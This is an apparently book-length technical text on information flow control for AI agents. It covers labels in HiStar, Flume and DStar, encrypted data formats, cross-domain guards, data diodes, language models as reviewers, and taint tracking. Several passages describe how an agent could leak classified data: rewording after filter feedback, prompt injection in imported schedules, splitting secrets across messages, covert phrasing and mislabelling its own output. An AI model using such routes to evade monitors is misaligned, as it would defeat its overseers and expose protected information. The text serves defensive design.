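*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, by Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, uses labels to keep a virus scanner from leaking the files it reads. A scanner has to read private files and needs frequent updates from the internet. The scanner ClamAV has over 40,000 lines of code, too many to audit after every update. HiStar runs it under a label that stops it from sending anything to the network or to the program that fetches updates. Only a 110-line wrapper can remove the label, and it passes the scan's result to the user.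 If the wrapper is correct, the scanner can't leak the files through the channels HiStar controls, whatever its code does. Scanning a 100 MB file took 18.7 seconds with or without the wrapper.

An agent could take the scanner's place, since it also reads private material and is far too large to audit. The wrapper's job would be harder, though, because an agent's report is free text that could hide almost anything, while a virus scan has a simple result.

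Asbestos leaked information because it raised a program's label automatically when a message arrived, and other programs could detect the change. Suppose two unclassified helper agents are each about to send the logistics agent a routine greeting. The analysis agent sends a SECRET message to the first helper if a convoy sails this week and to the second if it doesn't. The helper that receives the message becomes SECRET and can no longer write to the logistics agent. The logistics agent can then tell whether the convoy sails by which greeting fails to arrive. Krohn and Tromer argue in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* that Asbestos is inherently susceptible to leaks that Flume avoids. In HiStar and Flume, a program has to request any change to its own label. An agent with a floating label has the same flaw as Asbestos if an incoming message can raise the label.

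### Flume's test for a safe message

Flume adds labels to Linux, so it can confine existing software. Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, give each process, meaning a running program, a set S of secrecy tags. A tag shows that the process may have seen a certain kind of secret. The process also has a set D of tags that it is allowed both to add and to remove. A message from process p to process q passes the secrecy test if

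S_p − D_p ⊆ S_q ∪ D_q.

The recipient must be able to take on every secrecy tag that the sender can't remove. A second test, for integrity, requires the sender to be able to take on every integrity tag that the recipient can't remove.

Let a be the tag for Australian secrets and u the tag for American ones. The analysis agent has read both reports, so S_p = {a, u}. It cannot remove tags, so D_p is empty.

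| Recipient | Tags the recipient can take on | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK agent | {a, u} | {a, u} ⊆ {a, u} | Flume delivers the message |
| Australian agent | {a} | {a, u} ⊄ {a} | Flume drops it |
| Logistics agent | { } | {a, u} ⊄ { } | Flume drops it |

Whether the Australian agent can get around this by adding u to its own label depends on the policy the US chose when it created the tag. Under "export protection", any process may add the tag and read the data, but only the owner's trusted processes may remove it. The Australian agent could then learn the sailing date but couldn't tell anyone outside the system, because Flume gives networks, printers and users' terminals an empty label. Under "read protection", the owner also controls who may add the tag. The US would want read protection, especially because the Australian agent could otherwise still act on the date.

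Now suppose a release program has read the same reports and has D_p = {u}. The left side of the test becomes {a}, so the program's message reaches the Australian agent. The formula would apply this exemption to everything the program sends, which makes accidental releases likely. Flume therefore allows a program to declassify data only on connections it has marked for that purpose.

Flume drops unsafe messages silently because reporting the failure could reveal something about the recipient's label to the sender. An agent that gets no error may wait for a reply that can't come, or try to send the message another way. Flume can safely report errors that depend only on the sender's own labels and privileges, so an agent could at least learn that it isn't allowed to open an outside connection.

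Krohn and colleagues also describe a task that people now give to AI assistants. Bob wants to arrange a meeting with Alice without showing her his calendar. His program reads both calendars, so it takes on both their tags. It has permission to remove Bob's tag but not Alice's. It finds possible meeting times, removes Bob's tag and writes the times to a file that carries only Alice's. Alice can take the file out of the system, but Bob can't, because the times also reveal something about her calendar. This works because Bob has decided to reveal the times, but Flume does not check that the program wrote only times to the file.

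Flume's developers tested it on real software by adapting MoinMoin, a wiki with 91,000 lines of code. They changed about a thousand lines and added a security module of about the same size. The new version was 43% slower when reading pages and 34% slower when writing them, mostly because Flume runs outside the core of the operating system. Such a delay would probably matter much less for an agent that waits seconds for its language model than for a wiki.

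Flume has two practical limits. It depends on the security of the whole Linux system beneath it, whereas HiStar has a purpose-built core of fewer than 16,000 lines of code. Flume also labels whole processes, so if a developer runs the analysis agent and the logistics agent inside one Python program, they share a label and Flume can't control what passes between them.

### Carrying labels between machines

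A tag such as u means something only on the machine that created it. *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) describes DStar, a system that carries labels across a network. Each machine runs a program called an exporter, which translates local tags into names that other machines recognise. Each name includes the public key of the exporter that created it, so no central registry has to issue names.

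Suppose the analysis agent and the UK agent run on separate machines. A message between them goes through these steps:

1. The US machine's operating system checks that the message's label is at least as restrictive as the analysis agent's label.
2. The US exporter checks signed certificates showing that the owner of each secrecy category in the label trusts the UK exporter.
3. The US exporter encrypts the message and sends it with its label.
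4. The UK exporter translates the label into tags on its own machine.
5. The UK machine's operating system delivers the message only if the UK agent's label is at least as restrictive as the message's.

For agents without special privileges, these checks enforce

label(sender) ⊑ label(message) ⊑ label(recipient).

The certificates expire, which limits the damage from a compromised machine. In DStar's test web server, a certificate for a user's data lasted a few minutes, so an attacker who took over a front-end machine could access only the data of current and recent users.

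Signing a certificate took 1.37 milliseconds and checking one took 0.012. An empty message with one secrecy category and its certificate occupied 1,348 bytes. The effect on complete jobs varied much more:

| Job | System | Requests per second | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a two-page PDF | Linux | 7.6 | 137 ms |
| | HiStar | 6.3 | 161 ms |
| | HiStar with DStar | 5.2 | 194 ms |
| Return an 8 KB file | Linux | 110.3 | 15.7 ms |
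| | HiStar | 37.8 | 30.8 ms |
| | HiStar with DStar | 17.0 | 63.0 ms |
| Run a tiny script on another machine | Linux, without DStar | 160 | 6.3 ms |
| | HiStar, through DStar | 67 | 15.7 ms |
| | Flume, through DStar | 61 | 20.6 ms |

The first two jobs ran on a single machine. When the developers spread the PDF job over several machines, the minimum delay rose to 511 milliseconds. The overhead is severe for trivial tasks but modest for heavier ones, which usually include calls to a language model, so speed is unlikely to be the main objection to using DStar for agents.

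The more serious objection is that the owner of a label must trust the machines that receive its data. Zeldovich and colleagues say that trusting an exporter with a category has the same security implications as giving a program ownership of it. A trusted exporter can also sign a certificate that passes the trust on to another exporter. If the US trusts the UK's exporter with its reports, that exporter could therefore extend the trust to Australia's. The US must rely on the UK to respect the American policy, even though the decentralised label model lets only the US relax it. A compromised exporter could disclose everything that its machine sends or receives through DStar.

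Myers and Liskov had warned that Preparer can't expect secrecy if WebTax runs on a computer that Bob controls. They also noted that two machines must choose matching labels for the channels between them, or data could lose its restrictions by travelling to the other machine and back. For example, if the UK machine labelled every message it sent back to the US machine as unclassified, the analysis agent could remove the label from the sailing date by sending it to London and asking for a copy.

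### Labels attached to the data

DStar needs an exporter on every machine that handles a message. Allied governments can't rely on having an exporter when they exchange files through email, shared drives and commercial cloud storage. They can instead attach the label to the file and encrypt the contents.

The NATO standard STANAG 4774 defines the label's format, which includes the security policy that applies, a classification and any further categories. A reader must hold every value listed in a restrictive category, as with compartments, but only one of those in a permissive category, as with a reader set. The sailing date can therefore be SECRET and releasable to the US or the UK, without the artificial NO-AUS compartment that Bell–LaPadula required. A second standard, STANAG 4778, defines how to bind the label to the data, either in the same file or in a separate one, and allows a cryptographic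 signature over the label and the data.

The Trusted Data Format (TDF), which came out of the US intelligence community, packages data with its handling rules. An open version adds encryption and a server that controls the keys. The Zero Trust Data Format (ZTDF) builds on the open version for use among allies and carries a STANAG 4774 label. If the analysis agent sends the sailing date to the UK agent in this form, the process is roughly as follows:

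1. **Labelling.** The sender's software writes a label with the classification SECRET and the permitted readers US and UK.
2. **Signing.** The software computes a short fingerprint of the label and the text, and signs it with the sender's private key.
3. **Encrypting.** The software encrypts the text with a new random key, and then encrypts that key so that only a key server can recover it. It adds an access policy listing the attributes that a reader needs, with a checksum that ties the policy to the key.
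4. **Requesting the key.** The UK agent's software proves its identity to the key server and sends it the encrypted key and the access policy.
5. **Checking attributes.** The server uses the checksum to confirm that nobody has changed the policy. It compares the policy with the agent's nationality and clearance, as confirmed by an identity service. If they match, the server releases the key, and the agent's software decrypts the text and checks the signature.

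An Australian agent could copy the file, but the server would not give it the key. The owner can also tighten the rules on the server later, but this doesn't affect readers who already have the key. The open TDF specification also lets a sender split a key between several servers. If an American server held one part and an Australian server the other, a reader would need both governments' approval, much as in Myers and Liskov's label with two owners.

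The signature proves that the holder of a particular private key signed this label and text together and that neither has changed since, but not that the label is right. If an attacker hijacks the analysis agent and makes it mark the sailing date UNCLASSIFIED, the signature will still be valid. The access policy is a separate part of the file and needs checking too, because a file marked SECRET will open for everyone if its policy admits everyone.

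### What agent protocols carry

The two best-known agent protocols could carry a sensitivity label, but neither defines a standard one. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for messages between agents. In version 0.3, from July 2025, a message has an identifier, a role, its content and a general-purpose metadata field. Agents can also agree on extensions, and an agent can declare that it requires one. Two governments could therefore define an extension that puts a STANAG 4774 label in the metadata.

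Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect models with tools and data. The November 2025 edition has a general metadata field, standard annotations for whether content is meant for the user or the model and how important it is, and hints about tools, such as whether a tool only reads data. None of these indicates how secret the data is or who may receive it. Under the specification, client software must treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and a sensitivity label would need the same caution. SEP-1913, a proposal from late 2025, would add annotations for trust and sensitivity.

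A label field would achieve little by itself, because a receiver could ignore it. The UK agent's mediator would have to check the signature and confirm that the signer had authority to label this data. It would have to reject the message if the UK agent wasn't a permitted reader. Otherwise, it would need to add the label to the agent's context before the model saw the text. It would then compare the context's label with the recipient of every message and tool call, and attach the label to whatever the agent sent.

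The mediator also needs a rule for messages that arrive without a label. Treating them as unclassified would let any sender avoid the controls by leaving the field empty. It is safer to refuse them or give them the most restrictive label the channel can carry. In A2A, the receiving agent could require the extension. The guards that join classified networks can also read labels, but they handle a message only when it crosses between networks.

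### Restated and mislabelled conclusions

Encryption protects the sailing date only until the UK agent decrypts it. The agent can then write "the convoy sails on Tuesday" in a new message to Australia. The new message has no label, signature or access policy, and Australia can read it without a key, even though the key server worked correctly and the original file is still secure.

Labels on processes deal with this better than labels on files. Under Flume, the UK agent would still have the tags a and u after reading the message, so it couldn't send the date to Australia in any wording. It would therefore make sense to use encrypted files to carry data between countries, and labelled processes to control what agents do with it afterwards. The key server would release a key only to a machine that could prove it enforced labels. The US would still have to trust the UK's machine, as it would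 with DStar.

An agent that labels its own output can also get the label wrong. It might mark the sailing date UNCLASSIFIED because the sentence looks harmless, because an attacker told it to, or to get the message through. DStar prevents this by requiring the message's label to be at least as restrictive as the sender's. The agent may propose a stricter label, but not one below the join of the labels on everything it has read. For an encrypted file, the mediator should hold the signing key and apply the same minimum before signing.

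This minimum has the same weakness as the join. If a conclusion is more sensitive than its sources, DStar would still let it leave under the sources' label, unless someone with the authority to classify it had raised the label first.

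## Cross-domain guards between classified networks

A guard is a device that connects two security domains and passes only messages that satisfy predefined checks. A security domain is a network, or a group of systems, with one owner and one security policy. Armed forces and intelligence agencies usually keep a separate network for each classification level, and guards let them move selected data between these networks without merging them. The more restricted domain is called the high side, and the less restricted one is called the low side. Official documents often use the broader term "cross-domain solution" for the whole installation, including its guards, one-way links and monitoring.

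In the convoy case, the high side is the SECRET network where the analysis agent works, and the low side is the logistics agent's unclassified network. Guards also connect networks of the same classification. For example, the US and Australia can each run a SECRET network that holds material the other may not see. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), the owner of the cross-domain solution treats its own network as the high side in this case. The Australian network would therefore be the low side if the US owned the guard, and the high side if Australia owned it.

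DStar needs every machine that handles the data to enforce labels. A guard needs less cooperation, because it sits on the link between two networks and checks whatever arrives. But it has only the finished message and any label that came with it, with no record of what the analysis agent has read, so a conclusion drawn from a document is much harder to catch than a copy of the document.

### How a guard differs from a firewall

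Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Department of Defense briefing, says that a firewall closes doors that are normally open, while a cross-domain solution opens doors that are normally closed. The table combines Adam's comparison with the Australian one.

| | Firewall or ordinary gateway | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Networks it joins | Usually at the same level of trust | At different levels of trust |
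| What it inspects | Mainly connections and packets | The content of each message |
| Original network traffic | Usually forwards it | Ends the connection and starts a new one |
| Services it allows | Many, including web browsing and remote login | A few, such as messages and file transfer |
| Changing a label | No | Can regrade data from one level to another |
| Testing | Commercial or standard product testing | Special government testing and authorisation |

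A firewall might let the analysis agent connect to the port's email server without examining the text of the email. A guard would separate the email into its parts and examine the text.

Some cross-domain solutions provide access instead of filtering messages. Adam notes that these access solutions are the most common type installed. They let someone on the high side operate a computer on the low side. Key presses and mouse movements go down, and pictures of the screen come up. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that users may type information into the wrong domain by accident or on purpose. If the analysis agent controls an unclassified web browser this way and types "port weather Tuesday" into a search engine, the key presses will carry its conclusion to the low side. An organisation that gives agents this kind of access should treat the keyboard as an outgoing channel.

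### One message from the high side to the low side

Suppose an officer has decided that the port may know how many tugs to keep ready in a given week, but not the day they will be needed. The analysis agent prepares a tug request for the logistics agent. Its mediator labels the request SECRET, because the agent has read SECRET reports. Guards differ in detail, but a transfer that follows the Australian Cyber Security Centre's principles might go like this:

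1. The guard confirms the identity of the sending system and ends the network connection. It will later send the content over a new connection, so none of the original network traffic reaches the port. Engineers call this a protocol break.
2. A parser takes the file apart. If the file contains other files, such as a picture inside a document, the guard extracts each one and processes it separately.
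3. The guard converts each part to a simple standard format. For example, it might turn a word-processor document into plain text, which removes comments, earlier drafts and the author's name.
4. The guard compares the result with a schema, a formal description of the messages it may pass. The request must contain the expected fields with permitted values and nothing else.
5. The guard reads the label. The port may not hold SECRET data, so the request can continue only if the guard has a rule for regrading this type of message. The officer's decision has provided one.
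6. The guard searches for forbidden words, or "dirty words", such as code names, ship names and classification markings.
7. The guard checks that someone has approved the release. A standing rule can approve a routine tug request. Less predictable messages go to a human reviewer. The guard then changes the label to UNCLASSIFIED.
8. The message crosses a one-way link to the low-side half of the guard.
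9. The low-side half builds an ordinary network message and delivers it. The guard records the transfer and its decisions in a log for later audit.

If the request fails any check, the guard blocks it. If one of the guard's components breaks, the guard usually blocks all traffic until someone repairs the component. The Australian guidance allows an exception where losing the connection would do more harm than a leak, but then requires an urgent alert.

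The guidance also recommends that a failed transfer give users no security-related feedback. This matters more with agents because they can retry quickly. If the guard reported that it had blocked a message for containing the word "convoy", the analysis agent could change the word to "the ships" and resend the message. A guard can also monitor the volume and type of traffic and raise an alarm when either is unusual. Counting each agent's rejected messages would be a sensible addition.

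Encryption complicates step 2 because a guard has to decrypt data to inspect it. The guard couldn't check a file in the Zero Trust Data Format unless the key server gave it the key. It would then hold the decrypted contents of every file it checked, and each government that owned some of the data would have to trust it.

### The data diode

The one-way link in step 8 is usually a data diode, hardware that carries data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has nothing to transmit with, so no software fault or stolen password can reverse the flow.

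Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which the receiver acknowledges the data it gets. No acknowledgement can come back through a diode, so the guard switches to a protocol such as UDP, which sends data without waiting for a reply. Because the sender can't tell whether the data arrived, designers may have it send the data more than once or add codes that let the receiver repair errors.

A diode controls the direction of data flow but doesn't inspect content. On a path from high to low, it would let through both the sailing date and a tug request. Its purpose there is to stop an attacker on the low side from using the same path to get in. On a path from low to high, it protects secrets much better. If the only link between the SECRET network and the port is a diode pointing upwards, the analysis agent can receive the port schedule but can't send anything back, in any wording or code.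 This enforces Bell–LaPadula's ban on writing down in hardware. It blocks the agent's conclusions as fully as copied text, but it also prevents the agent from ordering tugs.

For two-way traffic, the Australian guidance recommends physically separate paths up and down, each with its own one-way controls and filters. The filters differ because the main danger going up is malicious content that could damage the high side, while the main danger going down is the loss of secrets.

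An attacker can combine the two paths. The guidance describes a case where someone on the low side sends up malicious software, which then leaks data through the path down. Prompt injection could work the same way. An attacker could add a sentence to the port schedule telling the analysis agent to mention the sailing day in its next message to the port. The usual filter for incoming files rebuilds each file, changing its underlying code but keeping its meaning. This can disable a malicious program hidden in the schedule, but it leaves the sentence intact because the filter is supposed to preserve readable text. Importing the schedule as a table of berths and times, with no room for sentences, would be much safer.

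### Redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable

A filter offers no protection against messages that skip it, and only limited protection if it has a serious bug. Designers therefore want the filters in a guard to be redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions*, a vendor guide, shortens this to "RAIN".

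"Always invoked" repeats Anderson's condition that the reference monitor must check every access. "Non-bypassable" means that there is no other route, such as a maintenance cable or a file type that the guard forwards without opening. A program called an orchestrator can enforce both by sending each message through the required filters in order. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that the release stage check a signature from the orchestrator to confirm that the message has gone through the filters.

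To deal with faulty filters, the US control AC-4(27), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, requires redundant and independent filters for each type of data. Filters are independent if they use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. The control gives the example of two JPEG filters that use libraries from different vendors.

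Suppose each of two filters misses one bad file in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same file only once in 10,000. If the misses come from a library they share, both may miss the same files, and the second filter adds almost nothing. Filters with different code can also fail together. Two forbidden-word filters from different vendors will both pass a paraphrase if neither list contains the words in it. So redundancy helps much more when a good check is badly implemented than when the check looks for the wrong thing.

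The guard itself also needs protection. The Australian guidance recommends resetting the filters for complex files between sessions, so that a malicious file can't leave anything behind. It also advises against configuring a guard while it is running and against giving one administrator control of the entire path. An agent with one administrator's password would still have control of the entire path if that password opened every part of it.

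### A record and a paragraph

The tug request is easy to check if it is a record with a fixed format:

| Field | Permitted values | This message |
|---|---|---|
| Type | TUG-REQUEST | TUG-REQUEST |
| Port | one of 8 codes | P3 |
| Week | 1 to 52 | 41 |
| Tugs | 0 to 7 | 3 |

The schema allows 8 × 52 × 8 = 3,328 different requests, none of which has a field for the day. The officer who approves the schema can work out what the port would learn from each one, and the guard can establish with certainty that a message is one of the 3,328. The guard can't establish that the port really needs three tugs, or rule out a covert channel based on an agreement that three tugs mean Tuesday. But each record can carry at most about 11.7 bits of information (log₂ 3,328), whatever the agent intends.

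The analysis agent could instead write to the port in ordinary English: "Please keep three tugs ready in week 41. It would help if the dredger were out of the main channel by Monday night." The second sentence is useful to the port, and the agent may have added it only for that reason. But anyone who knows that dredgers move aside for large ships can guess from it that a large ship will sail on Tuesday.

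| Check | Record | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to a simple format | Passes | Passes |
| Structure | One of 3,328 approved requests | Valid text, but almost any text would be |
| Forbidden words | The schema leaves no room for any | None present |
| Sailing day | No field can state it | The reader can infer it |

The officer could add "Monday" and "dredger" to the list of forbidden words, but the guard would then block many ordinary messages to a port. The agent could also get around the list by writing "before the pilots change shift". The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that forbidden-word lists alone won't stop deliberate attempts to take data out. They are more useful against accidents, such as sending a whole report with its SECRET banner still attached.

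Limiting the length of free text in a schema doesn't solve the problem. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but nobody could list the sensible ones and approve each in advance.

The label gives better protection. The mediator labelled both messages SECRET, but the guard has a regrading rule only for tug requests, so it stops the paragraph without interpreting the remark about the dredger. This works only if the guard can verify that the label came from the mediator and not from the agent.

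### Three guards

Radiant Mercury is a cross-domain guard that Lockheed Martin has developed since 1992 and the US Navy manages. The US Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) describes it as an automated system that can "sanitize, downgrade, guard, and transliterate formatted data". But it needs a reliable human reviewer for nonstandard messages, such as images and loosely formatted files. The document reports over 420 sites worldwide and 660 fielded systems.

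A guard sanitises a message by removing or changing anything the recipient isn't allowed to have. If the analysis agent's records include the sailing day in a separate field, for example, a guard could delete that field from the copy for the port and keep it in the copy for the UK. The day is harder to remove from a paragraph, where it is mixed in with other information.

Lockheed Martin (2010) claimed that the latest version could process hundreds of data formats and run up to ten times faster than earlier versions. The speed claim is hard to interpret without knowing how fast those versions were or what messages the company used to measure them.

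The US Air Force Research Laboratory built X-ARBITOR to succeed its ISSE Guard. According to the laboratory's fact sheet, *X-ARBITOR* (2021), the guard supports up to 22 domains and can transfer files including structured messages, Microsoft Office documents and PDFs. Its filters open embedded files repeatedly until nothing is left to unpack. Cryptography enforces the order in which data passes through the filters.

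An administrator can also add a new structured format to X-ARBITOR without new program code by describing it in the Data Format Description Language (DFDL). A general-purpose filter then uses the description to check messages. This would make the tug request fairly easy to add. X-ARBITOR still offers human review for other material, so its support for PDFs doesn't mean it can judge what a PDF reveals.

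The third example is High Speed Guard, from the US company Everfox. Intelligence Community News carried the company's announcement of a new version in August 2026, under the title *Everfox launches new high-speed guard*. Everfox claims that the guard brings together full-motion video, tactical messages and cloud-based command services, but the announcement gives no transfer rate. Everfox also cites the US military's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for faster access to data across domains. Faster transfer could be very useful to agents, but it would also increase the damage from a bad release rule, because a guard that wrongly regrades one type of message can release thousands of them before anyone reads the log.

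### Who tests and approves guards

In the US, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the office that sets requirements for cross-domain solutions and oversees their testing. The office also researches threats to these systems, according to its page, *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Its main requirements, known as Raise the Bar, cover design, development, assessment and use. They apply to solutions that protect US classified information and to those for export. The vendor Green Hills Software dates their first publication to 2018, and Adam notes that the office updates them every year.

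In a full laboratory assessment, testers examine all of a guard's features, including those a particular customer doesn't plan to use. After a later change, a narrower assessment covers everything that has changed since the last one. Separate tests cover the rules a guard enforces and the site where it operates. Adam states that a solution must be on the NSA office's baseline list before anyone may deploy it. X-ARBITOR joined the list after what the Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* announcement called months of rigorous laboratory assessment. Everfox says its guard has completed its latest test for the list.

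Adam estimates that building a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. In its 2012 budget document, the Navy planned to deliver version 6.0 of Radiant Mercury in the fourth quarter of 2013, but the US Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) lists the delivery for the first quarter of 2015. The newer document also describes how each version is tested. The developer first runs its own trials in front of government witnesses, then an independent team tests the software before it goes to NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency laboratories.

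Australia's guidance emphasises that a cross-domain solution approved for one use isn't automatically approved for another, because it may be unsafe with different data or different attackers. Replacing a human analyst with an agent on the high side should therefore prompt a new assessment, even if the guard stays the same, because the agent can send far more messages and may have read an attacker's instructions. The guidance also says that Australia had no authorised multilevel systems of the kind that hold all classifications together and rely on labels to separate them, and describes such systems as very hard to assure. Separate networks with guards between them are simpler, though labels on individual messages are still useful within each network.

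In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its approach to cross-domain security. It had previously published 13 principles, each describing a protection against a particular type of attack (UKAuthority, *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*). NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) asks organisations to understand the risks in each data flow and place controls along the whole route, rather than treat cross-domain security as a single appliance between two networks. The guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks by people who can find or buy exploits for unknown flaws and combine several of them.

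Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm summary, reports that the NCSC has six new design principles and no longer recommends the old ones for new end-to-end architectures. But the old principles will remain part of the NCSC's assurance scheme in the medium term, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The NCSC is also withdrawing its older design patterns for importing and exporting data, and plans to replace them over time.

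Digital Watch describes the new model as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between trust zones. This model fits an AI agent quite well. In the convoy case, the first controls would apply when the agent opens the reports, and its mediator would then supply a label that the guard could verify, whereas an appliance at the boundary must determine from the finished message whether it contains something secret.

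### The limits of filtering by meaning

*LLM Censorship*, the 2023 paper by Glukhov and colleagues that proposed the access scheme for models and tools described earlier, argues that filtering text by its meaning has theoretical limits. The paper is about harmful chatbot answers, but its argument also applies to secrets, and so to a guard that must decide whether the paragraph reveals the sailing day.

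One part of the argument starts by assuming that a filter could always determine whether running a program would reveal the date. Take any program P and write a new program, Q, that runs P and then prints "Tuesday". Q prints the date if P finishes and not otherwise, so using the filter on Q would also show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program, so the perfect filter can't exist.

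Turing's result rules out only a filter that is right every time. A guard can avoid the problem by refusing to carry programs, or it can reject any message it isn't sure about, even though some of those may be harmless. The tug schema is an extreme example of the second approach, accepting 3,328 messages and rejecting everything else.

Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a model can encode a forbidden answer in a form the recipient can decode but the filter can't recognise. Requiring plain English would block obvious ciphers, but not an ordinary phrase with a prearranged meaning.

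Their third argument, the most relevant to conclusions, is that someone can divide a forbidden answer into harmless pieces, get each piece past the filter and reassemble them. For example, the analysis agent might ask for three tugs in week 41, and on another day a different agent on the SECRET network might ask the port to move the dredger by Monday night. Neither message reveals a sailing day by itself, but the logistics agent receives both and could infer the day by combining them.

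A guard could keep a history and compare each new message with earlier ones, but it would have no record of what the recipient has learned elsewhere. Whether a sentence reveals the conclusion depends partly on what its reader already knows. A port worker who has just seen fuel barges move to berth 4 needs only a small hint, while the same sentence might reveal nothing to someone in another city. A better language model would make better guesses about what readers know, but even a perfect understanding of English wouldn't solve this part of the problem.

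### A language model as reviewer

A language model could still improve on a list of forbidden words. It might detect that the remark about the dredger points to Tuesday, and it could check every message without fatigue. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical assistance, and that they do worse as messages become longer or more frequent. Agents are likely to make messages both longer and more frequent.

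A hypothetical example shows how accurate such a reviewer would have to be. Suppose the guard handles 10,000 paragraphs a day, and ten of them reveal something secret. A model that catches 95% of those ten and wrongly flags 2% of the others would miss one leak every two days on average. It would also flag about 209 paragraphs a day, of which about 200 would be harmless. The human reviewers would have far less to read than before, but with so many false alarms, they might start approving messages without much thought.

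The model is more likely to let a message through if the sender keeps rewording it. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an agent has a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and an agent that learned from each rejection could improve its chances. It could also add a sentence telling the model that an officer had already cleared the message. A schema check can't be persuaded this way because it doesn't follow instructions in the data.

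A language model can meet two of the standard requirements for a guard, because the orchestrator can invoke it for every message and the network can be laid out so that no message bypasses it. A guard can also add redundancy by running two models from different vendors. The models would have different code, as AC-4(27) requires, but their independence is doubtful because they may have learned from much of the same text and could easily overlook the same hint.

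Testing is the biggest obstacle, since a large language model can't be tested completely, as Anderson requires. Testers could measure its error rate on a sample of messages, but a hijacked agent wouldn't choose its messages from that sample. Replacing the model with a newer version would count as a change to the guard and require another assessment. Vendors release new versions of language models much more often than the Navy has delivered new versions of Radiant Mercury.

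Osborne Clarke reports that general guidance on AI agents from the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US advises organisations to begin with discrete, low-risk tasks and keep established security controls in place. Approving the release of SECRET information is not low-risk, so it falls outside the tasks the guidance recommends starting with.

A model can be useful in a guard if it can block messages but not approve them. Its mistakes then can't release anything that the schema, the label check or the human reviewer would have stopped. Reviewers would have to avoid assuming that a message the model didn't block is safe, or they would be more likely to miss the leaks it missed.

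It may be better still to put the language model before the guard, on the high side. The model reads the paragraph and fills in a tug request with the port, the week and the number of tugs. The guard checks this record like any other and discards the original text. If the model misreads the paragraph, the port may prepare the wrong number of tugs, but the record has no field for the sailing day. The port also loses the advice about the dredger. If it needs such advice regularly, someone must design a field for it and decide which values are safe to release.

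## Taint tracking through programs and language models

A guard at the network boundary can examine only the finished message. Taint tracking marks sensitive data when a program first reads it and carries the mark to everything the program computes from it, so each outgoing message reaches the mediator with a record of what went into it.

### Sources, propagation rules and sinks

A source is a point where sensitive data enters a program, and a sink is a point where data leaves it. Propagation rules determine how marks move from sources to sinks. In the program below, `secret` is 1 if report 2 shows that a convoy sails this week, and 0 otherwise.

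```
1  secret = read(report_2)
2  berths = read(port_schedule)
3  y = secret
4  message = [berths, y]
5  send(australia, message)
```

| Line | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source marks what it returns | `secret` has the mark "report 2" |
| 2 | The schedule is public | `berths` has no mark |
| 3 | A copy takes the marks of the original | `y` has the mark "report 2" |
| 4 | A combination takes the marks of all its parts | `message` has the mark "report 2" |
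| 5 | The sink compares the marks with the recipient | The mediator blocks the message |

Collecting the marks of all the parts is another form of Denning's join, so the result would be the same even if the program performed a thousand calculations between lines 3 and 4.

The value of `secret` reaches `y` by an explicit flow. Now replace line 3 with two lines:

```
3a  y = 0
3b  if secret == 1: y = 1
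```

In this example of an implicit flow, the variable `y` ends up with the same value as before. But the 0 and the 1 came from the program's own text, which has no mark, so `y` has no mark either and the mediator delivers the message.

A tracker can try to catch it by keeping the mark of the condition in force while the instructions inside the branch run. The usual name for this extra mark is the program-counter label, or pc. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan step by step, gives a step that uses variables x₁ to xₙ the label

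pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ),

where λ(x) is the label of x. Line 3b would then mark `y` whenever `secret` is 1. If `secret` is 0, however, the assignment never runs. A tracker that follows only the instructions that run would leave `y` unmarked and deliver the message, so the Australian agent could read a delivery as "no convoy" and silence as "convoy". To prevent this, the tracker has to mark `y` in both cases, which means working out what the branch would have changed if it had run. That requires an analysis of the program's text.

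Implicit flows can carry more than a yes or no:

```
for d in ["Monday", "Tuesday", ..., "Sunday"]:
    if sailing_day == d: y = d
```

Here `y` takes the day from a public list, so it is unmarked even though it contains the whole answer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal model of programs that call language models, warns that ignoring control flow protects least when a program can easily turn data into control and back, because branches then leak data efficiently. The calculus tracks control flow, and the paper proves that it satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference. The proof does not cover what an observer learns from whether the program finishes.

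### TaintDroid

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) brought taint tracking to Android phones. Android let users allow an app to read their location and use the internet, but gave them no way to find out whether the app sent the location to a weather service or an advertiser.

TaintDroid's sources include the location sensor, microphone, camera, address book and device identifiers, and its sink is the network interface. It stores a 32-bit tag beside each variable, with one bit for each kind of sensitive data, and updates the tags as the app runs. Some of its rules catch leaks that a simpler design would miss. For example, an app may capitalise a letter by looking it up in a table that contains no sensitive data. The result must take the letter's tag as well as the table's, or an app could remove every tag from a text by converting it to capitals.

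Each message between apps has a single tag, as does each file. If each value in a message had its own tag, the receiving app could unpack a series of numbers as a string and lose some of the tags.

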